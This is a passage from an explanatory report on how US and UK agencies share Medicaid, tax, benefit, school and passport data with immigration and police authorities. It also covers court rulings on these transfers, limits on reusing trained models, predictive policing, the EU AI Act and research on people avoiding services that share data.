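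Chhabria kept medical information from ICE because the new policies did not explain what else the agency might receive or why it needed it. This protected patients' privacy, but an agent trying to find someone needs an address and phone number and has little use for a diagnosis.

### The January transfer

The older, stricter injunction was due to lapse on 5 January 2026. On 7 January Medicaid officials sent ICE the dataset on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens.

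Government lawyers later explained that the health department had given ICE data on people whom the federal Medicaid database listed as non-citizens. That category includes green card holders (lawful permanent residents), refugees and people with visas. The judge's limit depended on lawful residence, so the non-citizens needed to be sorted by immigration status before the file was sent, but evidently they were not.

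The states spent more than two months trying to find out what had happened. They asked the government to confirm that it was leaving out people with permission to live in the country. Its lawyers replied on 6 February that a green card or visa was "not completely determinative", since even a green card holder can face deportation. On 20 February the lawyers wrote that ICE was still working out the "edge cases" and had not put the data into any system its officers used. In March ICE offered to filter the file down to people with a final removal order. Just before the states went back to court, it promised to delete everything it had received since the December order. The states filed their motion anyway, partly because the promise did not cover data ICE had received earlier.

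At a hearing on 30 April, Chhabria warned that the government could not use the data if it could not be careful with it. In late May, after officials admitted the January transfer, he paused all sharing of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement.

Despite the pause, Medicaid officials made another mistake in July. While trying to send ICE records from states outside the lawsuit, they sent the January file again. ICE deleted it, and its wider search the next day found the half-dozen surviving copies of the original. Court filings that month also revealed that ICE had passed the January data to Palantir. The states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors no longer had it. According to NPR, the government replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the chat no longer contained it. Deleting a file from a chat does not remove copies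 already downloaded. ICE staff asked Palantir to delete the file, but the company did not immediately answer when NPR asked whether it had.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department was asking Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a wider group, potentially every immigrant without some form of permanent status. The states responded that ICE had a weak case for receiving more data when it could not identify the Medicaid records it already held.

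On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have the Medicaid data of people with valid, unexpired visas. He was also sceptical about ICE having the data of two groups with temporary permission to stay: holders of Temporary Protected Status, which covers people from countries in crisis, and people in the DACA programme, who arrived as children. "They are here lawfully," he said, according to Becker's. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the injunction's scope and remained unsure how it should apply to DACA. No agreement appears to have become public by early December, and it is unclear how much sharing has resumed.

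The December order failed in January and again in July. The government called the July transfer inadvertent and said ICE had not used the file for law enforcement, and no evidence has emerged to contradict this. A complete ban would probably have been easier to obey, because officials would not have had to sort the data. But it would also have denied ICE data that, on Chhabria's reading, the law entitles it to have.

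### What ELITE does with an address

ICE wants addresses partly for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), an app that Palantir built. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the Medicaid sharing in court, describes the app based on reporting by the news site 404 Media, which drew on agents' testimony in an Oregon case. ELITE maps possible deportation targets. An agent who selects one sees a file on that person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come from the health department, among other sources.

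The scoring method isn't public. An address that appears in several recent records presumably scores higher than one from a single old form, which would explain why a health programme's up-to-date records are so attractive.

According to 404 Media, ICE uses the app to find places where many people it might detain could be living. An officer can choose a block of flats on the map first and learn the names afterwards. A legal condition that each request must name a person doesn't restrict such searches once the data are in the app.

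It isn't clear whether ELITE ever contained the Medicaid records in dispute. ICE's lawyers told the states in March that the Medicaid data was still not in the agency's enforcement databases, so the app's health department addresses may have come from earlier transfers or another programme. The later disclosure that Palantir had received the January file weakens that assurance, but does not show that anyone loaded the file into the app.

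### Section 6103(i)(2), condition by condition

Congress rewrote the law on tax secrecy in 1976, after the Watergate scandal revealed that the White House had used tax files against its enemies. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code now makes everything the IRS holds about a taxpayer confidential unless an exception applies. No exception covers immigration enforcement, but several cover criminal investigations. A federal judge in Boston sets these out in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (Talwani, 2026).

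An agency that wants what people wrote on their own tax returns needs a court order. It also needs one to get an address for finding a fugitive, and must already have an arrest warrant for a federal felony. Section 6103(i)(2) requires no judge, but it covers only information that did not come from the taxpayer, such as financial papers that police seized in a raid and sent to the IRS. A request under it must meet these conditions:

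- The head of the agency, its inspector general or another listed official must make the request in writing.
- It must give the name and address of the taxpayer.
- It must state the tax period that the information relates to.
- It must cite the law under which the agency is conducting a criminal investigation or proceeding. Deportation is a civil matter and doesn't count.
- It must give the specific reason why the information is, or may be, relevant to that case.
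- It must identify the officers who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case, and only they may receive the information.
- Those officers may use it solely for that case.

The requirement that an agency supply an address to obtain one stems from a 1982 amendment. Congress provided that, for this exception, a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, does not count as information from the taxpayer. The White House counsel's office explained at the time that the IRS could not hand over somebody's seized papers without revealing whose they were. On that reading, the name and address only accompany other information that an investigator has properly requested.

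ICE wanted only taxpayers' addresses from the IRS. Until April 2025, the IRS manual instructed staff to refuse requests for addresses alone, because the law expects the requester to provide an address. The IRS and ICE signed an information-sharing agreement on 7 April, and the IRS deleted the instruction ten days later. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, resigned in protest.

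To use a criminal exception, ICE relied on the offence of wilfully failing to leave the country within 90 days of a final removal order. This was reasonable, since the people concerned had already received such orders and the state has a legitimate interest in enforcing them. But ICE's evidence was that when officers lack proof for a prosecution, they detain and deport the person through civil proceedings instead. An address obtained for a criminal case would be just as useful for a civil arrest, and the word "solely" forbids that use.

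### Three requests

On 5 June 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 7,615,279 people, whom it called "the full alien population". It gave no tax periods, admitted that some entries might have no address, and said its main aim was to "enrich the data". The IRS refused two days later. On 24 June ICE tried again with about 7.3 million records. IRS staff found four required elements missing, including a request from the head of the agency and the identities of the investigating officers.

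The IRS accepted the third request, made on 27 June, which covered about 1.28 million people. The conditions had so far helped by cutting the request by about five sixths. The IRS also screened out people who had not overstayed a final order by 90 days, and on 7 August it sent ICE 47,289 addresses.

In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the accepted request still lacked tax periods and specific reasons for each individual. A taxpayer-advice charity, a small-business association and two unions had brought the suit. At a hearing, the government said that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 addresses. It argued that this employee could count as engaged in every investigation because an investigation can begin with "a high-level view of agency data". Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly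 rejected this, holding that the requirement to be engaged in an investigation excludes anyone who merely relays the information. If a single officer could work on 100 cases at once, ICE would have needed to name 12,800 officers to cover its request.

### One record through the check

The IRS had 1.28 million entries to process, so it wrote software to decide which ones qualified. *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes what went wrong and gives made-up examples of entries that passed. Suppose ICE's file lists Ana Reyes with her Social Security number and gives her address as "REFUSED TO PROVIDE U.S. ADDRESS SAN ANTONIO, TX, 111110000".

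1. The software checks that the address field isn't blank. It contains text, so the record passes.
2. It looks for a number of five or nine digits, which it treats as a ZIP code, the American postcode. It finds 111110000 and accepts it without checking that such a code exists. It would have accepted 99999 or 00000 as well, or a five-digit house number with no ZIP code at all.
3. It compares her name and Social Security number with the IRS's files and checks for recent activity on the account. Everything matches.
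4. The IRS sends ICE the last address it has for her.

The software never compares ICE's address with the one the IRS has on file. In this example, ICE had no address for Reyes because she had refused to give one. She had given her address to the IRS because tax filers must provide one.

If ICE's file had no taxpayer number for a person, the software required an exact match on both name and address, so "AVE" did not match "AVE." and "STREET" did not match "ST". A difference of one full stop could therefore exclude a person whose address ICE already had, while someone with a taxpayer number who had refused to give an address was matched. Of the 47,289 matches, 42,695 relied on the taxpayer number and 4,594 on the exact name and address.

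The IRS and the judge counted the violations differently. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,360, had an incomplete or insufficient address in ICE's file. Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" because it had not checked the address at all in those cases (Hussein, 2026, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times'*). Both figures can be right, because the judge counted every unchecked address, whether or not it looked complete.

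A name with a taxpayer number identifies a person better than a name with a street address, just as Aadhaar numbers make matching more reliable in India, and the IRS software probably found the right person in most cases. But the address condition also stops agencies from using the IRS to look up people they cannot find, because Congress requires them to go to a judge for that.

ICE compared the 47,289 addresses with its own list and found that only about 33,000 were new, or 2.6 per cent of the people it had asked about. That is slightly below the range for the NHS tracing service, whose replies updated the Home Office's information in 3 to 8 per cent of requests.

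### Why two appeal rulings went opposite ways

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in February 2026 and against it in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that the two cases challenged different things.

In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, immigrant groups challenged the April 2025 agreement itself. On 24 February the court refused to block it. The judges found the statute's wording "crystal clear", because the 1982 clause removes a taxpayer's identity from the information that the IRS needs a court order to disclose. The IRS can therefore disclose an address in response to a valid request, even if the requesting agency asks for nothing else. The groups argued that Congress never meant the exception to allow bulk address searches, but the judges found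 no such limit in the text. They also held that the agreement created no new legal duties, so it wasn't the kind of final decision that people can challenge in court.

The September case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, concerned the software. Its plaintiffs challenged what the IRS actually did. The groups in *Centro* had challenged only the agreement, so the judges there declined to consider the address problem, which the IRS had admitted in February. On 8 September another panel of the court unanimously upheld Kollar-Kotelly's injunction, finding that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways. It did not require ICE to supply the taxpayer's address, and it did not limit disclosure to officers personally engaged in a case. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the opinion's finding that the software checked only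 for "any random five or nine digits".

The rulings are compatible, and together they allow ICE to obtain taxpayers' addresses under section 6103(i)(2), provided it already has an address for each person, names the officers working on the case and meets the other conditions. These conditions would rule out most requests for a million people, but would not stop an ICE investigator from checking whether a particular man with a removal order has moved. The February ruling is a serious loss for anyone who believed that tax records were closed to immigration officers altogether.

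### The Massachusetts order and the October appeal

Kollar-Kotelly's injunction binds the IRS, but ICE was not a party to her case. Four community groups sued both agencies in a separate case in Massachusetts. In their complaint, *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026), they recall that the IRS repeatedly promised not to let tax information be used for immigration enforcement, and that they passed this promise on to their members. One of the groups, which helps immigrants file tax returns, could no longer honestly repeat it.

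On 5 February 2026 Talwani barred ICE and DHS from viewing, using, copying or passing on the addresses the IRS had sent. An ICE official had told her that the data were on one government-issued computer, belonging to the "lead architect" of a DHS investigations unit, and that nobody else had access. The official did not say whether this person was a government employee or a contractor. ICE had not yet moved the data into its main databases.

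The government appealed to the First Circuit in Boston. According to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, it argued in a brief of 17 August that the tax code authorises the policy and that the groups have no standing to sue. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that at the hearing on 7 October the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the criminal exception could let it target nearly anyone's private returns. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so Talwani's order still stands.

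For people whose addresses ICE already has, this appeal matters more than the September ruling. A government victory in Boston would lift the only order that forbids ICE itself to use them, though the Washington injunction would still bind the IRS. The statute would also still limit who at ICE may see the data and why.

### Food aid and Social Security

Unlike with Medicaid, the states hold the detailed records of people who receive benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly known as food stamps. In May 2025 the federal Agriculture Department ordered the states to hand over names, Social Security numbers and addresses going back to 2020, saying that it wanted to find fraud. Its plans for the database also allowed some disclosure to law enforcement. Many states complied, but a group of mostly Democratic-led states refused and sued. In October 2025 a federal judge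 in San Francisco issued a preliminary order barring the department from forcing them, so they kept their records. The same states had no chance to refuse with Medicaid, because they had been sending those records to Washington for years. The October order protected only the states that sued, and it is unclear whether any food-aid data from the others has reached ICE.

Social Security, the federal pension and disability system, holds records on nearly everybody. On 30 October 2026 the agency announced a Client Data System that brings together earnings, benefits, marriage histories and staff notes on dealings with customers (Percival, 2026, *What Social Security's new system Means for your personal information*). The agency says it wants staff to find consistent information in one place. It already had a shared client database, and it isn't clear how much the new system adds. The main objection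 is that the announcement would let DHS request records. Gibson (2026), in *'Without the person's consent'*, counts 23 state attorneys general who have objected. *Attorney General Raoul Opposess Trump Administration's Plan* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) counts 22 and warns that DHS could use the details of people who have never dealt with the immigration system. The states have asked the agency to withdraw or narrow the plan. The Privacy Act lets it go ahead without a court's approval, so a lawsuit seems likely.

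DHS has already used Social Security data for other purposes. *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court* (Knutson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department told a federal court that Homeland Security agents had used the data in a wide search for voting fraud before the midterm elections. The Massachusetts groups had also asked Talwani to stop Social Security from sharing tax information with ICE, but she refused in January because the record did not show that such sharing had happened or was likely.

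### Before and after the transfer

Her refusal shows how hard it is to stop a transfer in advance, when a judge may have little more than an agreement to examine. The agreement between the IRS and ICE repeated the statute's conditions almost word for word, and in May 2025 a district judge found nothing unlawful in it. ICE sent its bulk requests the next month. The digits test, the single recipient and other evidence that the IRS was ignoring the conditions came out only after it had sent ICE 47,289 addresses.

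Judges were effective when they had that evidence and the holder still had the data. Kollar-Kotelly stopped further disclosures on 21 November 2025, and the IRS has reported none under the agreement since. She also required the IRS to notify her court before any new disclosure. It can do so under seal so that suspects don't learn of an investigation. The appeals court found this a reasonable balance because unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. Advance notice fills the gap left by the May ruling because the judge can see each new use of the exception before the IRS shares the data.

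Recovering data is much harder. The tax addresses were a relatively easy case if, as ICE said, they were all on one computer, but the court depended on ICE's word, and ICE's security record was poor. The IRS had reviewed ICE's protection of tax data in 2023, and some of the findings were still open when the addresses arrived in August 2025. ICE had submitted a plan to resolve them only that July, three months after signing the agreement, and gave no completion date. The agreement went ahead although the statute requires recipients to satisfy the IRS that they can keep the information safe.

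The Medicaid file had spread further, to several users and a contractor. An employee may have renamed the file, cut it down to one state or pasted part of it into another spreadsheet, and a search for the original would miss those copies. Alberto Briseno, the ICE official who reported the surviving copies, told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that searchers had found "every possible variation of the file". He was probably right, and a better-drafted order would not have changed that. The searchers also worked for the agency that wanted the data. A judge can order an outside expert to inspect the systems, but an inspection can't erase what agents remember or reverse a deportation.

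Courts can also put pressure on officials after a breach by withholding future data. In April, Chhabria told the government that it would lose the Medicaid records if it kept mishandling them, and in May he paused the sharing. The pause deprived ICE of records it was entitled to and presumably gave it a reason to be careful, but Medicaid officials sent the January file again less than two months later.

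Tax law also makes it a crime for officials to wilfully disclose a return or an address. A taxpayer can claim $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure without proving any financial loss. Stanmore Cooper, the pilot whose benefit records went to investigators, could not do this under the Privacy Act. The IRS has a defence if it misread the law in good faith, and this may succeed for the August 2025 transfer because the agency had at least tried to screen the requests. The defence would be much harder to use again, because the appeals court wrote in September that the IRS was "on notice twice over" about what was wrong with those disclosures.

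## Reusing trained models and face search

ICE could search for copies of the Medicaid file and delete them, but a trained model (software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data) keeps working after its owner deletes every record it was trained on.

Suppose a benefits office trains a model on 50,000 old claims to predict which new claims are false. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how much an applicant's age, rent or number of house moves adds to a claim's score. The office deletes the old claims and later emails the weights to a police force. Officers can use them to score people who have never claimed a benefit. They can also retrain the model on their own arrest records, so that it predicts burglary but keeps some of what it learned from the claims. No claimant's record has left the office, so a rule against disclosing records probably doesn't apply.

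Existing law covers some of this, because officers need details of the people they want to score and data protection law applies to those details. Some models also contain training data, and *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that attackers can recover it just by studying a model's answers. Yet a US executive order restricting transfers of bulk personal data to "countries of concern" did not extend to models trained on such data. Europe's data protection authorities took a stricter view in December 2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

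Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition software that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But this remedy applies to data obtained or used improperly, and the benefits office collected its claims lawfully.

### A purpose limit for models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to extend purpose limitation to trained models. Their example in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024) is a university hospital where psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings. Researchers anonymise the recordings and use them to train a model that detects signs of depression in speech. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on calls to its hotline. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The regulation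 does cover the scoring of each caller, but a caller who wants insurance will usually have to consent.

Under their proposal, nobody could train, use or pass on a model except for the purposes for which the hospital or other collector had gathered the data. A company that trained a model on somebody else's dataset would have to prove what the data were originally collected for, even if they were now anonymous. The insurer could neither use the hospital's model nor buy the recordings to train its own.

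Ordinary purpose limitation protects the people whose data was collected, but the insurer's model harms callers who may never have been patients at the hospital. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law should control possession of such a model before anyone applies it to a particular person. They also expect this limit to help research, because patients will be more willing to volunteer if they know how the results can be used.

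Developers would first assess how others might use a model, including in ways the developers did not intend. If any of those uses were high-risk, they would have to register the model and its purpose in a public database. An authority would decide whether they could publish the weights or must offer "hosted access", where outsiders send queries to the developer's server and never receive a copy of the model. Hosted access may be the most practical part of the scheme, because a developer can cut off a user but cannot recall published weights.

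General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the hardest case because companies train them on billions of documents that people wrote for many different reasons. The proposal would ban these models if it were read strictly, since no company could prove the purpose of each document. A looser reading would let a company register "general assistance" as the purpose, which would not rule out any use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want powerful models on the register, but registering a model would not define its purpose.

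Enforcement would also be hard. An officer who sees a score on a screen can't tell from it which model produced it or what data the model was trained on. An agency could also train a new model to imitate the old one. Much also depends on how broadly the developer words the purpose. The paper suggests "medical care", but a government could just as easily write "public safety". The proposal looks most workable for a public body that trains a narrow model on records it holds by law, because the owner is known and a statute states what the records are for.

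Its usefulness also depends on what an agency reuses.

| Reuse | Example | Do rules on records apply? | Would the proposed limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new users | A hospital's model goes to an insurer | Not to the transfer, if the weights are anonymous | Yes |
| Same model, new data | Police run face-matching software on passport photographs | Yes, to the photographs | Only if the software's own training data had a narrower purpose |
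| Old data, new model | School records feed a crime-risk score | Yes, unless the data are anonymous | Yes, if the score comes from a trained model |

### School and child-welfare records in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept two lists of people it considered likely to offend. For one, analysts gave people points for arrests, even where prosecutors had dropped the charges, and deputies repeatedly visited the highest scorers at home. The Tampa Bay Times found in 2020 that the programme had affected nearly 1,000 people in five years. Deputies wrote tickets for things like overgrown grass, and a former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued.

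The other list named about 420 schoolchildren who the office thought could become criminals. Analysts combined police files with grades, attendance and discipline records from the school district and child-welfare records on matters such as abuse or violence at home. A D or an F counted against a child, as did having been a victim. Parents were not told. The sheriff's office said it used the list to offer children mentoring and support.

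The office already had access to the child-welfare records because it investigated child abuse on the state's behalf. Federal law lets a school district share school records without parents' consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest, and the district treated deputies who worked in its schools as such officials. A list of possible criminals is hard to describe as an educational interest, so this condition appears not to have been met. After the newspaper's report, the federal education department opened an investigation and the district cut back the sheriff's access.

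Four residents sued over the home visits. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled. It admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and promised not to revive the programme. The settlement did not determine whether a sheriff may score children from their school records.

Pasco's method was a points table, so the proposed limit on trained models might not have covered it, but a firm rule on school records would have worked. Reporters could read the criteria in the office's manual. If the office had trained a model on the same files, there might have been no written statement that a bad grade counts against a child.

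### Passport photographs

British detectives with a picture of an unknown attacker normally start by searching photographs of people police have previously arrested. They ran 252,798 face searches of the Police National Database in 2024, up from 138,720 in 2023, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. If a search fails, they can ask the Home Office to search passport or immigration photographs.

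The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) sets out the published policy for these requests, which limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life. Staff must be satisfied that the search is in the public interest, likely to work and proportionate, that police have exhausted less intrusive methods, and that the Home Office may lawfully share the result.

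Police passport searches rose sharply to 417 in 2023, then nearly levelled off, with 377 in the first ten months of 2024. Immigration searches rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024, according to Privacy International. In 2023, police made about one passport search for every 330 searches of their own database.

Each search covers tens of millions of people, however, and a larger database produces more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search of 20 million police photographs would then wrongly match about 20 people, and a search of 58 million passport photographs about 58. If the attacker has never held a British passport, everyone matched in the passport search is innocent. Good software does much better on clear pictures, but CCTV images are often blurred, and a detective may have little other evidence.

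No Act of Parliament specifically authorises the searches. The Home Office relies on common law and what it calls a "patchwork" of equality, human rights and data protection laws. It keeps passport data for 80 years under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers hold without a statute. The limits on searching, like the NHS's assurances to patients, are a policy that ministers can rewrite. In October 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, said he wanted police to search the passport database for shoplifting and "crime generally". The Home Office has since denied that such searches happen. Privacy International and the campaign group Big Brother Watch formally warned the Home Office and the Metropolitan Police of legal action, but no court appears to have ruled.

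The best argument for the searches is that a rapist who has never been arrested is not in the police database. The Metropolitan Police told Liberty Investigates that face searches had significantly helped investigations into murder, rape and assault. In a survey by the data protection regulator, 68 per cent of people were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs.

The consultation also raised the possibility of letting police run these searches themselves, under conditions still to be settled. Having to persuade another department probably discourages casual use, so direct access could greatly increase the number of searches. The law reform charity JUSTICE wants such searches to be exceptional, used only as a last resort and independently authorised.

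### Driving licences

The UK's driver licensing agency, the DVLA, holds more than 50 million photographs, and police chiefs have asked to search those too. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed a clause on police access to licence records and said openly that it would enable face search. Computer Weekly's *Driving licence data could be used for police facial recognition* reports that Labour introduced a very similar clause in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, leaving ministers to set the detailed rules on access by regulation. An official factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill*, says the clause is meant to "regularise and clarify" access. GB News' *New driving law could see millions of motorists' information handed over* reported that at one stage the Home Office denied that the legislation gave police a power to use face recognition, and the DVLA said it would not share drivers'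 photographs.

Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to ban face searches of licence data. She argued that a government with no plans for such searches should have no difficulty supporting the ban (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Davies of Gower replied for the Conservatives that a blanket ban on searching one database could leave a gap in police capability, and that a broader framework should govern biometrics (Biometric Update, *UK Lords reject bid to block police facial recognition searches*). Both had a point, but a minister planning a broader framework could have accepted a ban until it was written. Peers rejected the amendment by 123 votes to 40 on 9 March 2026.

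The bill became law on 29 April 2026. *Crime and Policing Act*, by the law firm DWF, lists access to driver licensing information among the provisions that have begun to take effect. It is not publicly known whether police have used this access for face search. The peers had declined to add an explicit ban for drivers' faces like the one the German parliament wrote into its truck-toll statute, which prevented prosecutors from obtaining toll records.

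The planned Police Reform Bill may make the rules clearer. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a police force, but it focuses on live cameras and does not mention passport or licence photographs. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plans but said they did not define the watchdog's audit powers, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

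The proposal to limit models to the purpose attached to their training data would do little to protect passport holders, because developers typically train face-matching software on other people's pictures. Passport holders need a rule about who may search their photographs.

### The homicide-prediction project

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to identify people at risk of committing murder. The prime minister's office commissioned the project under Rishi Sunak. Officials first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". It used data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including records from Greater Manchester Police, to test whether more information would improve the risk scores that prison and probation staff already use.

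The data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered people's names, ethnicity and convictions, and the ages at which they first had contact with the police and first appeared as a victim, including of domestic violence. It also covered markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. According to the documents, the health markers were expected to have significant predictive power.

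The ministry replied that the project was for research only and used existing data on convicted offenders. It said it would publish a report. Statewatch argued that the documents also covered people without convictions and mentioned putting the system into operation. The two accounts of victims' data may be partly compatible, since many people with convictions have also been victims of crime.

Assessing the risk of convicted offenders is close to the purpose for which probation services keep records, but much further from the reason someone reports domestic violence to the police. Data protection law gives research more freedom to use personal data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow this only if the resulting model were also used only for research. Under that condition, the ministry could publish its findings but could not give probation officers the model.

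Homicide is also so rare that even a good model would mostly flag people who won't kill anybody. Suppose that 100 of 500,000 people will kill somebody next year, and that the model catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would wrongly flag about 5,000 people, or about 62 for every killer it caught. That might be tolerable if the consequence were extra support, but not if it were a Pasco-style visit.

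### A changed purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly regulates changes to an AI system's purpose. It defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider, usually the developer, specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain purposes, including assessing someone's risk of offending and many kinds of face search.

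Suppose a hospital uses software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, and a police force adapts it to predict which people on bail will reoffend. Article 25 makes the force the provider of a high-risk system. The force must manage the risks, check the data, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. The original provider loses that role but must cooperate with the force, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the system to high-risk use.

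Article 25 of the EU AI Act shifts responsibility but does not require the new purpose to be compatible with the old one. The police force must document why the hospital originally collected the personal data, but the Act does not require it to respect that purpose. For most police uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. Data protection law still applies, including the GDPR's compatibility test, but it may not cover anonymous model weights.

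These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in May the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. Systems used only for national security are exempt.

Since February 2025, a separate ban has covered AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Pasco's list of children seems to make this kind of prediction, but the ban might not cover its points table because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include rules that people write entirely by hand.

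### One model for every task

Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, so a police force that turned a chatbot into a tool for scoring suspects would become its provider. Such a change is hard to notice. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that the same model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort child-protection referrals, and that each new application requires only a new prompt. Older tools needed a budget, labelled data and specialists, and somebody had to define the task before a tool could be built. An officer can change what a general-purpose model is used for without buying or installing anything.

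Koops's definition of function creep is also harder to apply to a model that its developer sells for any task. The definition compares what a system does with its "proper activity", and such a model has none, so the police force would have to define one for itself.

The usual safeguards also depend on a fixed task. A force can measure how often face-matching software makes mistakes, but there is no single correct summary of a witness statement to check against. An officer has to read the statement to check a summary properly, which removes most of the time saved. Extra checks for high-stakes uses may not help either, because a routine summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger.

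Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use in policing until there is evidence for specific tasks, and giving an independent body the power to decide when there is enough evidence. They would also treat any product built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrowly it is marketed. This rule is useful to buyers because a tool sold only for writing reports may be capable of much more.

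Their case for a pause is weaker where the task has a checkable answer. A force could give a model 1,000 old referrals that experienced staff had already sorted and count its mistakes, much as it would with a purpose-built tool. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model. A general pause would also keep officers from recovering time they now lose to paperwork. The British government is moving the other way and has set up a national centre called PoliceAI.

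General-purpose models also make old records more useful to police. Pasco's analysts worked with grades, absences and other data that fit in a table. A general-purpose model can read thousands of pages of social workers' notes and pick out families who mention drugs or a violent relative. The agency could do this without training a model on the notes, so the limit on training that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose would not stop it. That leaves controls on who can open the notes and what they may ask the model. A force could approve particular tasks instead of whole models and log every prompt, so that an inspector could see when officers began using a report-writing tool to rank suspects.

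## Whether people avoid services that share data with police

The deterrence effect occurs when people avoid a service because they fear that its data will reach the police or immigration authorities. For example, a mother who knows that police can search her social worker's notes may tell the social worker less, or stop calling. American researchers usually say "chilling effect", a looser term that also covers fear of immigration enforcement in general.

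If many people avoid services that share data with police, they go without treatment or food, and the records become less useful to police. ICE values Medicaid addresses because they are recent, but addresses soon become outdated when patients drop out, and the people ICE is looking for have the most reason to do so. Medical researchers already face a similar problem because immigrants who use less care appear less often in hospital records, as *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* explains.

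The most useful studies follow citizens, who are entitled to benefits and can't be deported. If citizens stop claiming, a minister can't argue that they weren't entitled to the benefits and that the state therefore loses nothing.

### Secure Communities and food stamps

ICE ran the Secure Communities programme from 2008 to 2014 and restarted it in 2017. When local police arrested someone, the person's fingerprints went automatically to DHS. If they matched the record of somebody deportable, ICE could ask the police to hold that person for up to 48 hours. ICE activated the programme county by county, which let economists measure its side effects. It did so partly because many places lacked the right scanners.

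*Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018) studied households headed by Hispanic citizens who had not finished high school. It compared the share claiming benefits before and after ICE activated a county, subtracted the change among black and white households there, and compared the result with the same calculation in counties not yet activated. Suppose food-stamp use fell by three points among Hispanic households in an activated county and by one point among their neighbours, while the two groups moved together in a county still waiting. The estimated effect would be a two-point drop. A recession would produce this pattern only if it hit Hispanic households harder than their neighbours and its timing matched ICE's activations.

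The share of households on food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points from 21 per cent, so about one in ten households that would have claimed them did not. The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, a payment to poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, or 30 per cent. Nearly three in five recipients of that payment have no other income.

Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, offered another explanation in Route Fifty's *Why Crackdown Fears May Keep Legal Immigrants From Food Stamps* (2018): "It might be fewer people." That could lower a raw count of claimants, but Alsan and Yang measured the proportion of citizen households that claimed, and the share of Hispanic citizens in their survey data did not change when the programme started. Fear would also explain why claims fell most where more non-citizens lived and where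 ICE more often held people for minor offences, and fell less in places with many Puerto Ricans and Cubans, who ran little or no risk of deportation. Households that had claimed before also dropped out, so ignorance of the benefits can't be the main reason.

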